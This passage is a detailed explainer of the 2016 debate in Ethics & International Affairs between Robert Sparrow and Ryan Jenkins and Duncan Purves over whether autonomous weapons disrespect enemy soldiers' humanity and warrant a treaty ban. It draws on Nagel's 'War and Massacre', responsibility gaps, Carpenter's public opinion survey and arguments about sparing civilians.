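# Robert Sparrow's exchange with Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves over "Robots and Respect"

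## What did Sparrow argue in "Robots and Respect"?

*Robots and Respect* is an article on the ethics of autonomous weapons, which campaigners call killer robots. The philosopher Robert Sparrow published it in the spring 2016 issue of *Ethics & International Affairs*. He argued that killing enemy soldiers with these weapons fails to respect the soldiers' humanity, and that this is reason enough to seek a treaty against the weapons. The philosophers Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves replied in the fall 2016 issue with *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow*. Sparrow answered in the same issue with a three-page rejoinder, *Robots as "Evil Means"?*.

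Sparrow is a professor at Monash University in Australia and a founding member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. Jenkins and Purves had written a 2015 paper with Bradley Strawser, which The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* lists among works denying that robots can appreciate reasons. They later wrote *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* with Michael Skerker, which grants that critics have struggled to say why being killed by a machine should differ morally from being killed by a soldier. The exchange was friendly, and Sparrow's article thanks both of his later critics for comments on drafts.

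The dispute belongs to just war theory, which concerns when people may go to war and how they may fight. Two rules from the part about how to fight, called *jus in bello*, matter here. Distinction allows attacks on combatants and forbids deliberate attacks on civilians. Proportionality forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military advantage sought. The tradition also recognises a class of weapons that nobody should ever use, however useful they might be. Such a weapon is *malum in se* (plural *mala in se*), or evil in itself. Sparrow wants to add autonomous weapons to this class. His examples of what already belongs to it, in Ethics & International Affairs' *EIA Interview with Robert Sparrow on Autonomous Weapon Systems and Respect* (2016), include poisonous gases, fragmenting bullets and rape as a weapon of war.

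### The weapon, and what Sparrow concedes about it

Under Sparrow's working definition, an autonomous weapon system (AWS) can find possible targets and choose which to attack without human oversight. It is also complex enough that, even when it works perfectly, some uncertainty remains about whom or what it will attack and why.

The first part of the definition follows the US Department of Defense. The second is meant to exclude merely automatic machines such as the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends American warships against incoming missiles. Sparrow's clearest case of an AWS is a weapon whose behaviour depends largely on machine learning, though he means the definition to cover other complex robots too. He pictures a scale from the landmine to the human being, and he is interested in the machines in the middle, which look a little like agents and a little like tools. Much of the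 argument depends on which of the two they are.

Before making that argument, Sparrow rejects a popular objection to AWS, that robots will never be able to tell legitimate targets from illegitimate ones. He thinks the critics are right for the foreseeable future about fighting in cities or against insurgents, where a robot would have to tell a rifle from a folded umbrella, and a gravely wounded soldier from one lying in ambush. But there are few civilians to hit in anti-submarine warfare, tanks and aircraft have distinctive shapes and radar signatures, and an army can confine its robots to a marked area. In such settings, he says, AWS might discriminate very reliably, perhaps better than people, as the American roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued. Even there, it would be hard to tell a sinking ship that is no longer a threat from one that is still fighting, because the two may look much alike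 to a sensor. Sparrow nevertheless concludes that AWS are not inherently indiscriminate.

So an objection to AWS as such cannot rest on poor targeting. Sparrow also worries that robots make war easier for the side that owns them, and therefore more likely, but the objection cannot rest on this either, because remotely piloted drones raise the same worry just as much. He reasons that if something is wrong with AWS in particular, it must lie in the relation between the people who use them to kill and the people they kill.

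### Nagel's principle

Sparrow draws his account of that relation from Nagel's *War and Massacre* (1972), an essay published during the Vietnam War. Nagel tried to explain why some acts in war are wrong even when they would do more good than harm. He called this position absolutism. An absolutist cares first about what one is doing, and to whom, whereas a utilitarian cares first about what will happen.

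Nagel starts from the idea that hostility is a relation between persons and must be justified by something about the particular person who suffers it. He offers a rough principle that whatever we intentionally do to another person "must be aimed at him as a subject". The act should express an attitude to that person, not only to the situation, and the person should be able to recognise this.

Nagel argues that a principle of this kind still permits some killing. If a soldier is throwing grenades at your position and you fire a machine gun at him, you are responding directly to the threat he poses. If you shoot his wife and children, who are standing nearby, to distract him, you are using people who threaten nobody as a way of getting at him. A person is a legitimate target if he is presently harmful, regardless of guilt, so you may attack a gentle conscript driving a tank towards you but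 not a hairdresser in an enemy city who supports every crime of his government.

Nagel also suggests asking whether the attacker could justify the act to the victim personally. A soldier with a bayonet can say "It's either you or me," but nobody could justify the bombing to the people of Hiroshima by saying that they had to burn to give their government an incentive to surrender.

The same idea limits how one may attack a combatant. Nagel condemns dum-dum bullets, flamethrowers and napalm because they do far more to a human being than is needed to stop a soldier. This explanation does little to support a case against robots, since a missile does the same thing to a body whoever or whatever fires it, so Sparrow has to base his conclusion on the relationship itself.

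Relying on Nagel is risky for Sparrow because Nagel's absolutism might in practice mean pacifism. Nagel wonders in a footnote whether modern war has become too impersonal and too large to count as an acceptable form of hostility at all, though he does not pursue the thought and doubts that a technology determines how it is used. In another note he admits he is not sure why we may try to kill those who are trying to kill us, rather than merely stop them. Sparrow adopts the principle on the understanding that it must guide the conduct of war rather than forbid it, so it has to permit some killing.

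Sparrow reads the principle as requiring an "interpersonal relationship" between attacker and target. An attacker who properly applies the rule of distinction already stands in this relationship, because considering whether the other person might have a right not to be attacked means treating them as someone who can have rights. Both belong to what Kant called the kingdom of ends, the community of rational beings who owe one another respect.

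### The argument in steps

Put as numbered premises, Sparrow's case runs like this:

1. An attack on a person in war is permissible only if it is compatible with respect for that person's humanity.
2. Respect requires an interpersonal relationship: somebody directs the attack at the target as a subject and acknowledges what makes the target a legitimate one.
3. When an AWS kills, either the robot does the killing, or the robot is a tool with which the person who launched it kills.
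4. If the robot does the killing, nobody decides that this person should die, and the relationship is missing.
5. If the robot is a tool, a relationship does exist, between the commander and the target.
6. Shared social understandings partly settle what counts as respectful treatment, and at present they condemn sending a robot to kill a human being as profoundly disrespectful.
7. So if the robot is a tool, the relationship is one of disrespect.
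8. Either way, killing with an AWS violates the respect that underlies *jus in bello*, however well the weapon picks its targets. AWS are therefore *mala in se*.
9. That is sufficient ground for working towards a treaty that prohibits them.

Premises 1 and 2 come more or less from Nagel. The argument divides in two at premise 3, and Sparrow is more confident in one half than the other.

### If the robot does the killing

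Sparrow believes the thought in premise 4 lies behind most public unease about AWS. When an AWS launches an attack, he writes, "there is no one who decides" whether the person at the other end is killed or spared. An officer sent the machine out, but the machine picked the target, and it is not a person. To Sparrow, the absence of a human intention at that point seems deeply disrespectful, and would be even if the machine never hit a civilian.

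Sparrow sees a difficulty in talking this way. It treats the robot as a killer in its own right, which is odd unless the robot is a moral agent. But if the robot were a full moral agent, it would be hard to maintain that nobody had made the decision. The premise therefore requires a robot with enough agency to take the decision away from the commander but too little to stand in a moral relationship itself.

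Sparrow had described just such a machine nine years earlier, in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an AWS that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their arms. The machine acts for bad reasons, not because of a malfunction, and Sparrow asks whom we should try for the war crime. He had come to the subject from work on robot pets, when he noticed how much robotics research the military was paying for. Sparrow (2010), in *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems*, recalls his fear that military robots would blur responsibility until nobody could answer for particular deaths.

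The programmers may have warned the buyers that the system could attack the wrong targets, and an autonomous system can by its nature make choices they did not foresee. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. The case for blaming the commander seems stronger, since we hold officers responsible for artillery shells that land off target, but if the machine is really choosing its own targets, the officer would be punished for the machine's choices. To hold the machine itself responsible, we would have to be able to punish it. Punishment requires suffering, and Sparrow saw no prospect of a machine whose suffering would matter morally. He compared the case to that of child soldiers, who are too autonomous for their commanders to control but not autonomous enough to be blamed for what they do.

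The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this problem the "responsibility gap," which arises when a machine causes harm and we cannot fairly hold any human responsible for it. The philosopher Heather Roff applied the term to autonomous weapons. The gap bears on respect because, in Sparrow's 2007 view, the least we owe an enemy is that someone accept responsibility for the decision to kill him. In 2016 he adds that where there is a gap, a commander who launches an AWS cannot plausibly claim to acknowledge the humanity of the people it kills.

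In "Robots and Respect", Sparrow no longer wants to rest the case on the argument about responsibility. He says that argument has been controversial, and he suspects it depends on a richer notion of autonomy than his working definition supplies. He thinks at least some of the weapons then in early development are likely to have no agency.

Sparrow says outright in the abstract of his manuscript of *Robots and respect* (2016) that the strongest form of the argument depends on regarding the robot as the killer. This is a large concession, because if many real weapons are only tools, the strongest form does not apply to them. But Sparrow leaves the advocates of AWS with an awkward choice, because the more they praise a weapon's ability to make complex decisions without human input, the harder it becomes for them to call it a mere instrument of the commander's will.

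### If the robot is a tool

If the officer who authorises the launch is the one who kills, there is a person at each end of the attack. The officer does not know exactly who will die, but Sparrow does not think this rules out respect, since the same is true of people who fire cruise missiles or lay mines. The relationship Nagel asks for can exist, but Sparrow claims it is a bad one.

The claim depends on a conventional account of respect, on which shared social understandings partly decide what counts as respectful treatment. Sparrow relies heavily here on a brief remark in another of Nagel's footnotes. Nagel asked why it seems fitting to punch a man who insults you, but not to slash his tyres. He answered that in our culture a punch is itself an insult and not just an injury. Convention can therefore help determine what an absolute restriction covers.

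Sparrow draws an analogy with the treatment of the dead. Nearly everyone agrees that mutilating an enemy's corpse is a war crime. Since a corpse cannot suffer, the wrong must lie in what the act expresses about the person who died. What counts as mutilation depends partly on custom and may change over time, but the duty to respect even dead enemies is more fundamental and changes much less. Sparrow thinks killing by robot is similar, in that the duty of respect is fixed and custom determines which acts breach it.

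The comparison with mutilating corpses shows that at least one rule of war forbids an act purely because of its meaning, so nobody can dismiss the objection to AWS merely by pointing out that the victim suffers no more than he would have otherwise. The likeness may be limited, though, because a soldier who mutilates a corpse usually means to show contempt, while an officer who launches an AWS may not, and may regret that the war requires it. The argument works only if custom determines the meaning of the act regardless of what the officer intends.

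As evidence that custom does condemn AWS, Sparrow cites an opinion survey that found high levels of hostility to robots that are allowed to kill. He is more careful in the manuscript than in the journal version, presenting the link from hostility to disrespect as the most plausible interpretation of the survey. He also writes in the manuscript that making someone liable to be killed by a robot "is to treat them like vermin", a sentence that is not in the journal version.

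The vermin image goes back to *Killer Robots* (2007), where Sparrow argues that we treat the enemy like vermin if nobody accepts responsibility for killing him. In the 2016 manuscript, using a robot is enough, even when an officer is responsible for its use. *Killer Robots* explains why the treatment is like that of vermin, while the manuscript relies on readers to feel the likeness. On Sparrow's view, their feeling it is part of what makes the comparison true.

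Defenders of AWS can reply that, in military language, a drone is a platform and the weapon is the Hellfire missile it carries. A soldier hit by a Hellfire dies the same death whether it came from an AWS, a remotely piloted Predator or a helicopter with a crew, so they conclude that the robot can't be an evil weapon. Sparrow answers that the defenders must be consistent. They responded to premise 4 by saying that the robot is only the means by which the commander kills. If it is the means when we ask whether there is a relationship between killer and killed, it must also be the means when we ask whether the commander has chosen a decent way to kill. He adds that a combatant who sends out an AWS launches the robot and does not herself launch the missiles.

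The answer seems right, but it shows only that a robot can be the thing we judge. Whether we should judge against the robot still depends entirely on premise 6.

### From disrespect to a ban

Sparrow sees the campaign for a treaty as an attempt to write a widely shared moral intuition into international law. He concedes that it is somewhat unsettling to make a weapon evil in itself by legislation, since that evil ought to be recognisable without a law. But he thinks there are precedents. People came to see chemical weapons as unacceptable only after a period of argument, and the campaign against cluster munitions took a similar course. He says that if the campaign against AWS succeeds, we will look back on it as having recognised truths that existed before the ban.

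This claim is compatible with Sparrow's appeal to convention, though the two may sound at odds. He specifies that by convention he means shared social understandings, not formal rules. The wrongness of AWS could therefore be independent of any treaty and still depend on what people think. He concedes in a note that AWS would no longer be wrong if people stopped thinking they were.

Some critics of the campaign called it premature, because nobody could yet know whether robots would behave better or worse than existing weapons. Sparrow replies that he objects to the use of robots and not to its effects, so there is no need to wait for the effects. As a legal basis, he mentions the Martens clause of the Hague Convention, which on the campaigners' reading prohibits weapons contrary to "the dictates of the public conscience". The clause suits his argument because both make a weapon's status depend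 partly on what the public finds intolerable.

Sparrow writes that the case against AWS is "much weaker than critics might prefer", because it has to appeal to convention to settle what respect requires. He still holds that it is strong enough to justify an international treaty against developing and deploying the weapons. He says he has shown an ethical case for working towards such a treaty, but states would have to decide for themselves whether that case outweighs the military advantage they would give up by signing. He thinks philosophers may have little to contribute to that decision.

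## Do autonomous weapons show less respect than missiles and mines?

Jenkins and Purves base their first objection on the fact that armies already use widely accepted weapons to kill people they cannot see or name. They call Sparrow's distinction between AWS and these weapons "illusory". If they are right, Sparrow's argument proves too much, because his reasons for rejecting AWS are equally reasons for rejecting cruise missiles.

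Skerker and colleagues, a group that includes both Jenkins and Purves, later listed the features of AWS that critics complain of and that other long-range weapons seem to share. The person who authorises the attack does not know who will die. At the time of launch there may not even be a fact about who will die. And that person has no personal relationship with the victim. With these features filled in, a reconstruction of the charge looks like this:

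1. If a feature of AWS makes killing with them disrespectful, it does the same for any other weapon that has the feature.
2. Accepted weapons, such as cruise missiles, have the features that Sparrow's argument relies on.
3. Killing with accepted weapons is not so disrespectful as to be wrong in itself.
4. So those features do not make killing with AWS wrong in itself.

Sparrow could reject step 2 by finding a feature that only autonomous weapons have, or reject step 3 by objecting to some of the accepted weapons as well.

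The charge is not a defence of AWS. The philosopher Aron Dombrovszki thinks that critics hold AWS to an unjustified double standard, but he exempts Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, who noticed the problem and tried to construct an argument that would rule out only AWS. Judging by their reply, Jenkins and Purves did not think Sparrow had found such an argument.

### Three officers

Suppose one officer fires a cruise missile at the coordinates of an enemy barracks 1,000 kilometres away. Another lays anti-personnel mines around a fort, in a marked field fenced to keep civilians out. A third releases an AWS to attack enemy soldiers in a marked area that civilians have left. The long-range missile comes from Sparrow's article, and the fenced minefield from his rejoinder.

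| | Cruise missile | Fenced minefield | AWS in a marked area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who intends the death? | The officer | The officer, if anyone crosses the fence | The officer, if the AWS is a tool; nobody, if the AWS does the killing |
| Who will die? | Unknown to the officer, but more or less settled at launch | Still open when the officer lays the mines | Still open at launch, and dependent on what the machine selects |
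| What attitude could the victim recognise? | "You are at our enemy's base" | "Keep out" | "You are one of our enemy's soldiers" |

If the AWS is a tool, all three officers intend enemy soldiers to die, and none of them has a particular soldier in mind. The officer who lays the mines would be content if everybody stayed outside the fence.

Sparrow distinguishes between a victim whose identity is merely unknown and one whose identity is not yet fixed. Somebody with better information than the missile officer could name the people in the barracks, whereas nobody can list the people who will tread on the mines. The distinction is not that sharp, because a subsonic cruise missile needs about an hour to fly that far and people walk in and out of barracks. Still, the AWS adds a further uncertainty. If you knew in advance where everybody would walk, you would know whom the mines would kill but not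 whom the AWS would kill, because on Sparrow's definition its targets are not fully predictable even when it works perfectly.

It is hard to see why this extra uncertainty should matter to respect, since a general who sends a platoon into the same area can't predict which enemies the platoon will shoot either. In the platoon, a person makes the final choice. But that difference makes the uncertainty matter only if we already think a person must make the choice, which is what Sparrow had to show.

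For the victim, being attacked with an AWS may even be more respectful than being attacked with a mine. Skerker and colleagues suggest that Sparrow may have missed the point of Nagel's principle, which they think concerns the person attacked more than the attacker. On their reading, we respect an enemy when we target him for something he chose to do, such as becoming a combatant, and not for his ethnicity or where he happens to be. An AWS that picks out armed soldiers meets this standard better than a mine, which kills anyone who steps on it. Sparrow could answer that an AWS can sort people correctly without anyone acknowledging them as people. That seems fair, but an officer who lays mines doesn't acknowledge the particular person who steps on one either.

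*Target profiles* (2020), by the disarmament group Article 36, offers another distinction, between attacks in which a commander stipulates where and when to apply force and systems that use sensors to apply force to a "what". An officer who fires a missile chooses a place and a time, while one who deploys an AWS chooses a kind of target and leaves the rest to the machine. This looks like a real difference in control, but it seems to group mines with AWS, because a pressure-triggered mine is also set off by a kind of thing.

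### How much Sparrow had already conceded

Sparrow had already drawn the comparison with missiles and mines in his original article. He accepted it, though he remarked that it is "not entirely favorable" to either kind of weapon. People often feel uneasy about anonymous killing at long range, and perhaps especially about landmines and improvised bombs, so pointing out the likeness to AWS might make them more uncomfortable with existing weapons. In a note, Sparrow adds that the Ottawa treaty prohibits the use and stockpiling of anti-personnel mines.

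Cruise missiles are a much better example than mines for defending AWS by comparison with accepted weapons, because a treaty already treats mines as unacceptable.

Sparrow could have used the public's unease to reject step 3 and said that remote, anonymous killing is wrong whatever the weapon. He chose not to because he thought it might appear illogical to reject AWS on these grounds as long as just war thinking has not decisively rejected other weapons that kill unknown people at no risk to the user. The broader claim would also have condemned a large part of a modern arsenal and left no reason for a treaty to single out AWS.

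Sparrow had largely accepted the point Jenkins and Purves were pressing about anonymity and distance. He had two candidates left for a feature that only autonomous weapons have, which are that the machine seems to choose and that the public regards killing by robot as disrespectful.

### Does a machine that seems to choose break the link?

Sparrow suggests that an AWS, unlike a missile, might have something in it that comes between the officer's intention and the death, even if it has only a semblance of agency. In a passage of the rejoinder that Skerker and colleagues quote, he says that the robot's agency would make it implausible to say that the person who launched it killed anyone.

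The philosopher Michael Robillard rejects this picture. He writes in the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *What the present debate about autonomous weapons is getting wrong* (2017) that there are "no killer robots, just us". Skerker and colleagues summarise him as arguing that an AWS makes no genuine decisions and only acts on conditional orders that humans programmed into it, so its designers are responsible for the deaths. They reply that soldiers stand in a moral relationship with the people who use weapons against them, not with those who design the weapons. Otherwise an enemy might be entitled to attack an elderly engineer who had helped to design an aircraft thirty years earlier. This is a good reply about designers, but it leaves open the simpler view that the officer who uses the weapon is the one who kills.

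If the link did break, there might be nobody to hold responsible for the death. Jenkins and Purves discuss responsibility gaps only in their notes, where they say that this is "not a new problem" and that they have addressed it elsewhere. Skerker and colleagues restate the reply that, if AWS became flawless replacements for soldiers, it would be mysterious why it should matter that nobody could be blamed for a mistake the machines never make. They also use a difficulty Sparrow himself had raised, which is that a machine with enough moral agency to sever the relationship between officer and victim could itself take responsibility, so the gap would close.

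Robillard and Strawser had argued that soldiers are often victims of "moral exploitation", because others outsource moral responsibility to them when they are in a vulnerable position. In their 2016 notes, Jenkins and Purves suggest that replacing soldiers with AWS might resolve this. On their view, the fact that we can't make moral demands of a machine may count in its favour.

The point about flawless machines is weaker than it first appears, because it deals with war crimes. Sparrow originally required that we be able to hold someone responsible for the enemy combatants we kill, and a flawless machine kills them too. A better reply is that when the machine does what the officer wanted, she can be held responsible for the result just as the missile officer can, because she sent it to kill enemy soldiers in that area and it did. There could be a responsibility gap only when the machine does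 something she did not intend. Even then, Schieman argues in *The Soldier's Share* that our existing moral understanding of war is enough to settle who is to blame.

Jenkins and Purves have since changed their position on whether AWS differ from missiles. In their 2020 paper with Skerker, they say the relevant moral difference is that an AWS "targets combatants for harm on its own". A missile officer on a submarine has still made the targeting decision, and can grapple with its weight however far away his victims are. The three confine this claim to sophisticated machines that follow the rules of war at least as well as soldiers do, and grant that a simpler AWS is just a means by which a person kills. So Jenkins and Purves's original charge still holds for simpler weapons, and there Sparrow has to rely on what the public thinks.

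### What the public objects to

If what counts as respect depends partly on shared social understandings, two weapons can differ morally because people feel differently about them. Many people accept cruise missiles but recoil from killer robots, and on this conventional account of respect, that difference could be enough to answer the charge.

Jenkins and Purves allow that public aversion to a technology counts against adopting it. But they say that many things sway public opinion, and only some of them are a guide to what is morally true. They think ethicists should not let public opinion settle the matter, particularly where no robust moral distinction supports it. This reply relies partly on their first charge. Having argued that nothing else separates an AWS from a missile, they can say that the aversion doesn't reflect a moral difference.

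Sparrow can reply that this misunderstands how conventions work. A gesture can be an insult simply because people take it as one. But this reply requires that a convention against killing by robot actually exists, and we can look for evidence of one.

For evidence, Sparrow cites Charli Carpenter's *US Public Opinion on Autonomous Weapons* (2013). Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts, had the polling firm YouGov question 1,000 Americans between 10 and 12 May 2013. YouGov matched the sample on age, race, income, politics, military status and several other characteristics, and the margin of error was 3.6 percentage points.

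Carpenter told people that several nations were developing weapons that could "independently make targeting and firing decisions without a human in the loop", and asked how they felt about the trend towards using completely autonomous weapons in war. Carpenter also asked whether people would support a campaign for a global treaty requiring human involvement in every decision to take a human life. Some people were given wording that mentioned "killer robots" or "lethal robots" and others more neutral wording, to check whether the campaigners' language changed the answers.

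| | Using the weapons in war | The campaign to ban them |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly in favour | 10% | 33% |
| Somewhat in favour | 16% | 20% |
| Somewhat opposed | 16% | 9% |
| Strongly opposed | 39% | 10% |
| Not sure | 18% | 28% |

Carpenter found 55% against the weapons and 53% for the campaign. These majorities fall well short of the near-universal condemnation of mutilating corpses, to which Sparrow compares killing by robot. About a quarter of the sample favoured the weapons. The respondents were all American, which matters because Nagel requires that the victim be able to recognise the attitude behind the attack. It may not be enough for the attackers' society to regard the use of robots as disrespectful if the victim's does not.

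Neither question mentioned respect, but Carpenter also asked people to explain their answers, and she described the results a year later in Good Authority. Three of the four most common tags for opponents' comments were "humanity", "moral conscience" and "civilians". Some opponents had practical worries, such as terrorists hacking the weapons or a future tyrant turning them on Americans. Very few mentioned a robot uprising.

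The worry about civilians is mostly about bad targeting, which Sparrow had set aside. The comments about conscience are closer to what he needs. One person wrote that killing should be subject to conscience, "an attribute machines lack". But this person was treating the robot as the one that decides, as the survey question had encouraged people to do. When Sparrow appeals to convention, he assumes that the robot is a tool and that an officer, who presumably has a conscience, does the killing. So the comments are better evidence for the intuition that nobody decides than for the claim he uses the survey to support. He might reply that the meaning of an act depends on how people see it, whether or not they understand the machine. Perhaps it does, but people could correct a mistaken belief about how a weapon works without giving up any custom about respect.

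Another comment fits the claim better. The respondent wrote that without a person watching the damage, "you are basically washing your hands" of the pain you cause to real people. This complaint is about the attitude of those who send the robot, and it seems to apply equally to the officer who fires a cruise missile and never sees the barracks.

Jenkins and Purves also hint at fear as an explanation. In a note, they cite two well-known papers on how people judge danger, Chauncey Starr's *Social Benefit Versus Technological Risk* (1969) and Paul Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987). Starr argued that people tolerate far greater risks when they choose them than when others impose them. Slovic found that laypeople judge a hazard largely by how dreadful and unfamiliar it seems, and not just by how many people it is likely to kill. We have to infer why Jenkins and Purves cite these papers, but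 it is probably to illustrate how things can sway public opinion without being a guide to moral truth. People may recoil from AWS much as they recoil from nuclear power, and we could then learn little about respect from their reaction.

Carpenter's results give this explanation some support. Her first post on the survey, *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2013), quotes an undecided respondent who feared "too much room for error" or "the terminator in real life". A later survey experiment, *Algorithmic Aversion?*, found that Americans' attitudes depended significantly on how error-prone they believed AWS to be compared with human-operated weapons.

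On the other hand, Carpenter found the most opposition among the highly educated, the well informed and the military, with active-duty troops the most opposed. If people disliked AWS mainly because the weapons were unfamiliar, we would expect roughly the opposite pattern. Less informed people may have had the same fears but ticked "not sure", and soldiers may be more opposed because they know more about how equipment fails. But soldiers also have the best claim to know what one soldier owes another, so their opposition is some of the better evidence Sparrow has.

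Sparrow's argument could still hold even if the feeling that killing by robot is disrespectful began in fear. Customs about the dead may come partly from old fears of ghosts and disease, yet mutilating a corpse is still an insult. His argument requires that people now regard killing by robot as disrespectful, whatever the origin of the feeling. Carpenter did not ask people whether they regard it that way. Skerker and colleagues say they don't wish to dismiss such data as irrelevant, but they want it critically scrutinized before anyone treats it as decisive evidence that AWS are *mala in se*.

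Sparrow accepts that the revulsion might fade, as he says it did with artillery and submarines. But he suspects that outrage at killer robots will intensify, because people have social and psychological incentives to maintain the distinction between "us" and "them". This prediction is plausible, but it is odd for him to rely on it. If the outrage lasts for that reason, it may have more to do with how people feel about robots than with how they think we should treat enemy soldiers.

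## Can it be wrong to use a weapon that would spare civilians?

Sparrow's argument is about what we owe enemy soldiers. In their second charge, Jenkins and Purves also consider nearby civilians. They suggest that if an army could permissibly send soldiers into some situation, but could expect to kill fewer civilians by sending AWS instead, sending AWS would be "consistent with an intuitive understanding of respect".

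The claim is only that sending the AWS would be compatible with respect, not that the army must send it. It also applies only to attacks that soldiers could permissibly carry out, so it doesn't justify using robots to do something that would be a crime if soldiers did it.

Suppose an enemy company holds an airfield where some civilians still work. If a commander takes it with infantry, she expects ten civilians to die, which proportionality allows. If she sends AWS, she expects four to die. She expects to kill fifty enemy soldiers either way.

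| | Send infantry | Send AWS |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians expected to die (invented) | 10 | 4 |
| Enemy soldiers expected to die (invented) | 50 | 50 |
| Jenkins and Purves's verdict | Permissible, by assumption | Compatible with respect |
| Sparrow's verdict | Permissible, by assumption | Wrong in itself |
| A consequentialist's verdict, other things equal | Wrong | Required |

Sparrow has to say that the commander should send the infantry or call off the attack. If the airfield matters too much for her to call off the attack, following his view means losing six civilian lives for the sake of fifty soldiers who will die anyway.

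Nagel's test of whether an attacker could justify the act to the victim makes this uncomfortable. The commander would have to tell the airfield workers that she did not use machines that would probably have spared more of them, because doing so would have disrespected the soldiers she was trying to kill. The workers would be unlikely to accept this. Many of the soldiers might not either, since they would presumably rather their own civilians lived.

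Skerker and colleagues restated the argument in 2020 and connected it to a different part of Nagel's essay. Nagel objected to attacking a country through the "mundane life and survival" of its people instead of its military capacity. They reason that nobody can accuse an army of this if it avoids civilian casualties completely. That is true, but Nagel was objecting to armies that aim at civilians. If the ten workers die because they are standing near the fuel tanks, the infantry hasn't aimed at them, so it meets Nagel's requirement as well as the AWS would. The AWS do better by this standard only to the extent that human soldiers shoot civilians on purpose.

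### Is this just consequentialism?

Sparrow is suspicious of arguments that appeal to lives saved. He told Ethics & International Affairs that "consequentialism plus science fiction" can justify any conclusion. If you grant your opponent a weapon with all the benefits and none of the drawbacks, and agree that only outcomes matter, you have nothing left to argue about. He says, for example, that we should refuse to firebomb an enemy kindergarten even if doing so would terrify the enemy into surrendering and save many lives.

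But no army could permissibly send soldiers to firebomb a kindergarten, so Jenkins and Purves's claim doesn't cover the case. A consequentialist would have to favour the firebombing if it saved enough lives, but Jenkins and Purves can condemn it, as Sparrow does.

The two views also differ over enemy soldiers. If the AWS would instead kill four civilians and 200 enemy soldiers, while the infantry would still kill ten civilians and fifty soldiers, someone who only counts the dead would now send the infantry. Someone who thinks civilians have a special claim on us might still send the AWS, provided the extra soldiers were legitimate targets and killing them wasn't gratuitous.

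So it is possible to defend AWS for the sake of civilians without being a consequentialist. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, also defend killing by robots while accepting a just war theory in which total welfare is not decisive. By contrast, the international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller calls his own argument in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) "unabashedly consequentialist". In an earlier article, *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), he argues that if a state could minimise civilian casualties by using AWS instead of soldiers, the Geneva Conventions' First Additional Protocol would require it to use them, whereas Jenkins and Purves argue only that using them would be permissible.

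Jenkins and Purves do think the number of lives saved can matter. Heller quotes their 2015 paper with Strawser, in which they object to AWS on other grounds but allow that cutting civilian deaths from 10,000 to 1,000 might well override the objection. Their 2016 defence against Sparrow is different, because there they suggest that there may be no objection based on respect to override.

### Two civilians instead of three

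Sparrow's original article had already responded to a similar argument from Arkin, who thinks robots need only be better than soldiers, not perfect. Sparrow grants that soldiers set a low standard, and finds Arkin's evidence from the attitudes and behaviour of American troops in Iraq persuasive. But he thinks this is the wrong standard to use. A soldier who deliberately or negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants is not excused because other soldiers typically kill three. Sparrow suggests that because innocent lives are at stake, the right standard might be perfection.

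This is right about excuses, but the commander at the airfield is choosing whom to send, not excusing killings that have already happened. If one platoon usually killed three civilians for every ten combatants and another usually killed two, she should surely send the second, and she could do so without thinking that the two deaths were all right.

Sparrow would reply that we can reasonably expect soldiers to comply perfectly with the rules, even though they seldom do, and that we can't expect this of a machine. But "expect" can mean either "demand" or "predict". We demand that soldiers not murder civilians, though we may still predict that some will. The commander's figure of ten is a prediction, and she can't reduce it to zero by demanding compliance. Jenkins and Purves acknowledge in a note that nobody can legitimately demand that AWS minimise civilian casualties, but they think this matters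 only if it leaves nobody responsible for the deaths.

Even the standard of perfection also allows some foreseen civilian deaths, because proportionality permits them. If all ten workers would die as side effects of lawful attacks by the infantry, the infantry would have complied perfectly, and so would AWS that killed four in the same way. Sparrow's answer to Arkin would then give the commander no reason to prefer the infantry.

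It has more force if the four deaths would be mistakes, as when an AWS shoots a mechanic because it misidentifies his wrench as a rifle. Sparrow writes that the "merely statistical form of discrimination" robots can achieve may fall short of what we owe civilians. The mechanic's family could complain that nobody had considered him at all. But if the infantry would shoot more mechanics by mistake, more families would have a complaint, and it isn't obvious that their complaints would be less serious.

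The two sides also disagree about how likely such a case is. Sparrow argues that ethics is "a realm of meanings". In his view, telling murder from lawful killing requires applying concepts like intention, legitimacy and justice, and he thought computers would be unable to do this for the foreseeable future. Jenkins and Purves reply that it is "quite likely" that AWS will do better than soldiers. They argue that machines can outperform us whether or not they understand what they are doing, and cite AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, and Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011.

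Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so it is not much like weighing civilian lives against a military advantage. But at the airfield, the AWS may only need to be better at telling mechanics from soldiers. Heller argues that most of the law's distinctions depend on visible things, such as a uniform or raised hands, rather than on what someone is thinking.

### Asking the civilians

Another defence of AWS appeals to what civilians want. Brian Williams, who wrote a book on the CIA's drone war, argued that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes to operations by the Pakistani army because the army was much more destructive. If civilians would choose AWS for similar reasons, using AWS might seem to respect their wishes as well as reduce deaths.

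Sparrow calls this argument "a red herring". The civilians may have had no part in starting the war, but a foreign army arrives where they live and offers them a choice between robots and "poorly trained and/or racist heavily-armed 19-year-olds". It may be rational to choose the robots, but Sparrow thinks such consent is in many ways coerced and hardly justifies the army in using them. He also says that in most cases we would have to guess what civilians would say. In his view, any force the argument has comes from the lives saved, not from consent.

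Sparrow seems right that a choice between two threats can't make an attack permissible. But Jenkins and Purves start from an attack that is already permissible. Given that the commander is going to take the airfield, the workers' preference looks like a good reason to use the method that endangers them least, even if we don't call it consent. A better reply for Sparrow would be that using AWS disrespects the enemy soldiers, and the workers can't waive the soldiers' complaint for them.

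### What makes a weapon evil in itself?

In his rejoinder, Sparrow asks more generally why any weapon should be off limits, however much good it would do. He admits that the idea is "a confronting one", since it seems people could use any weapon for good or ill.

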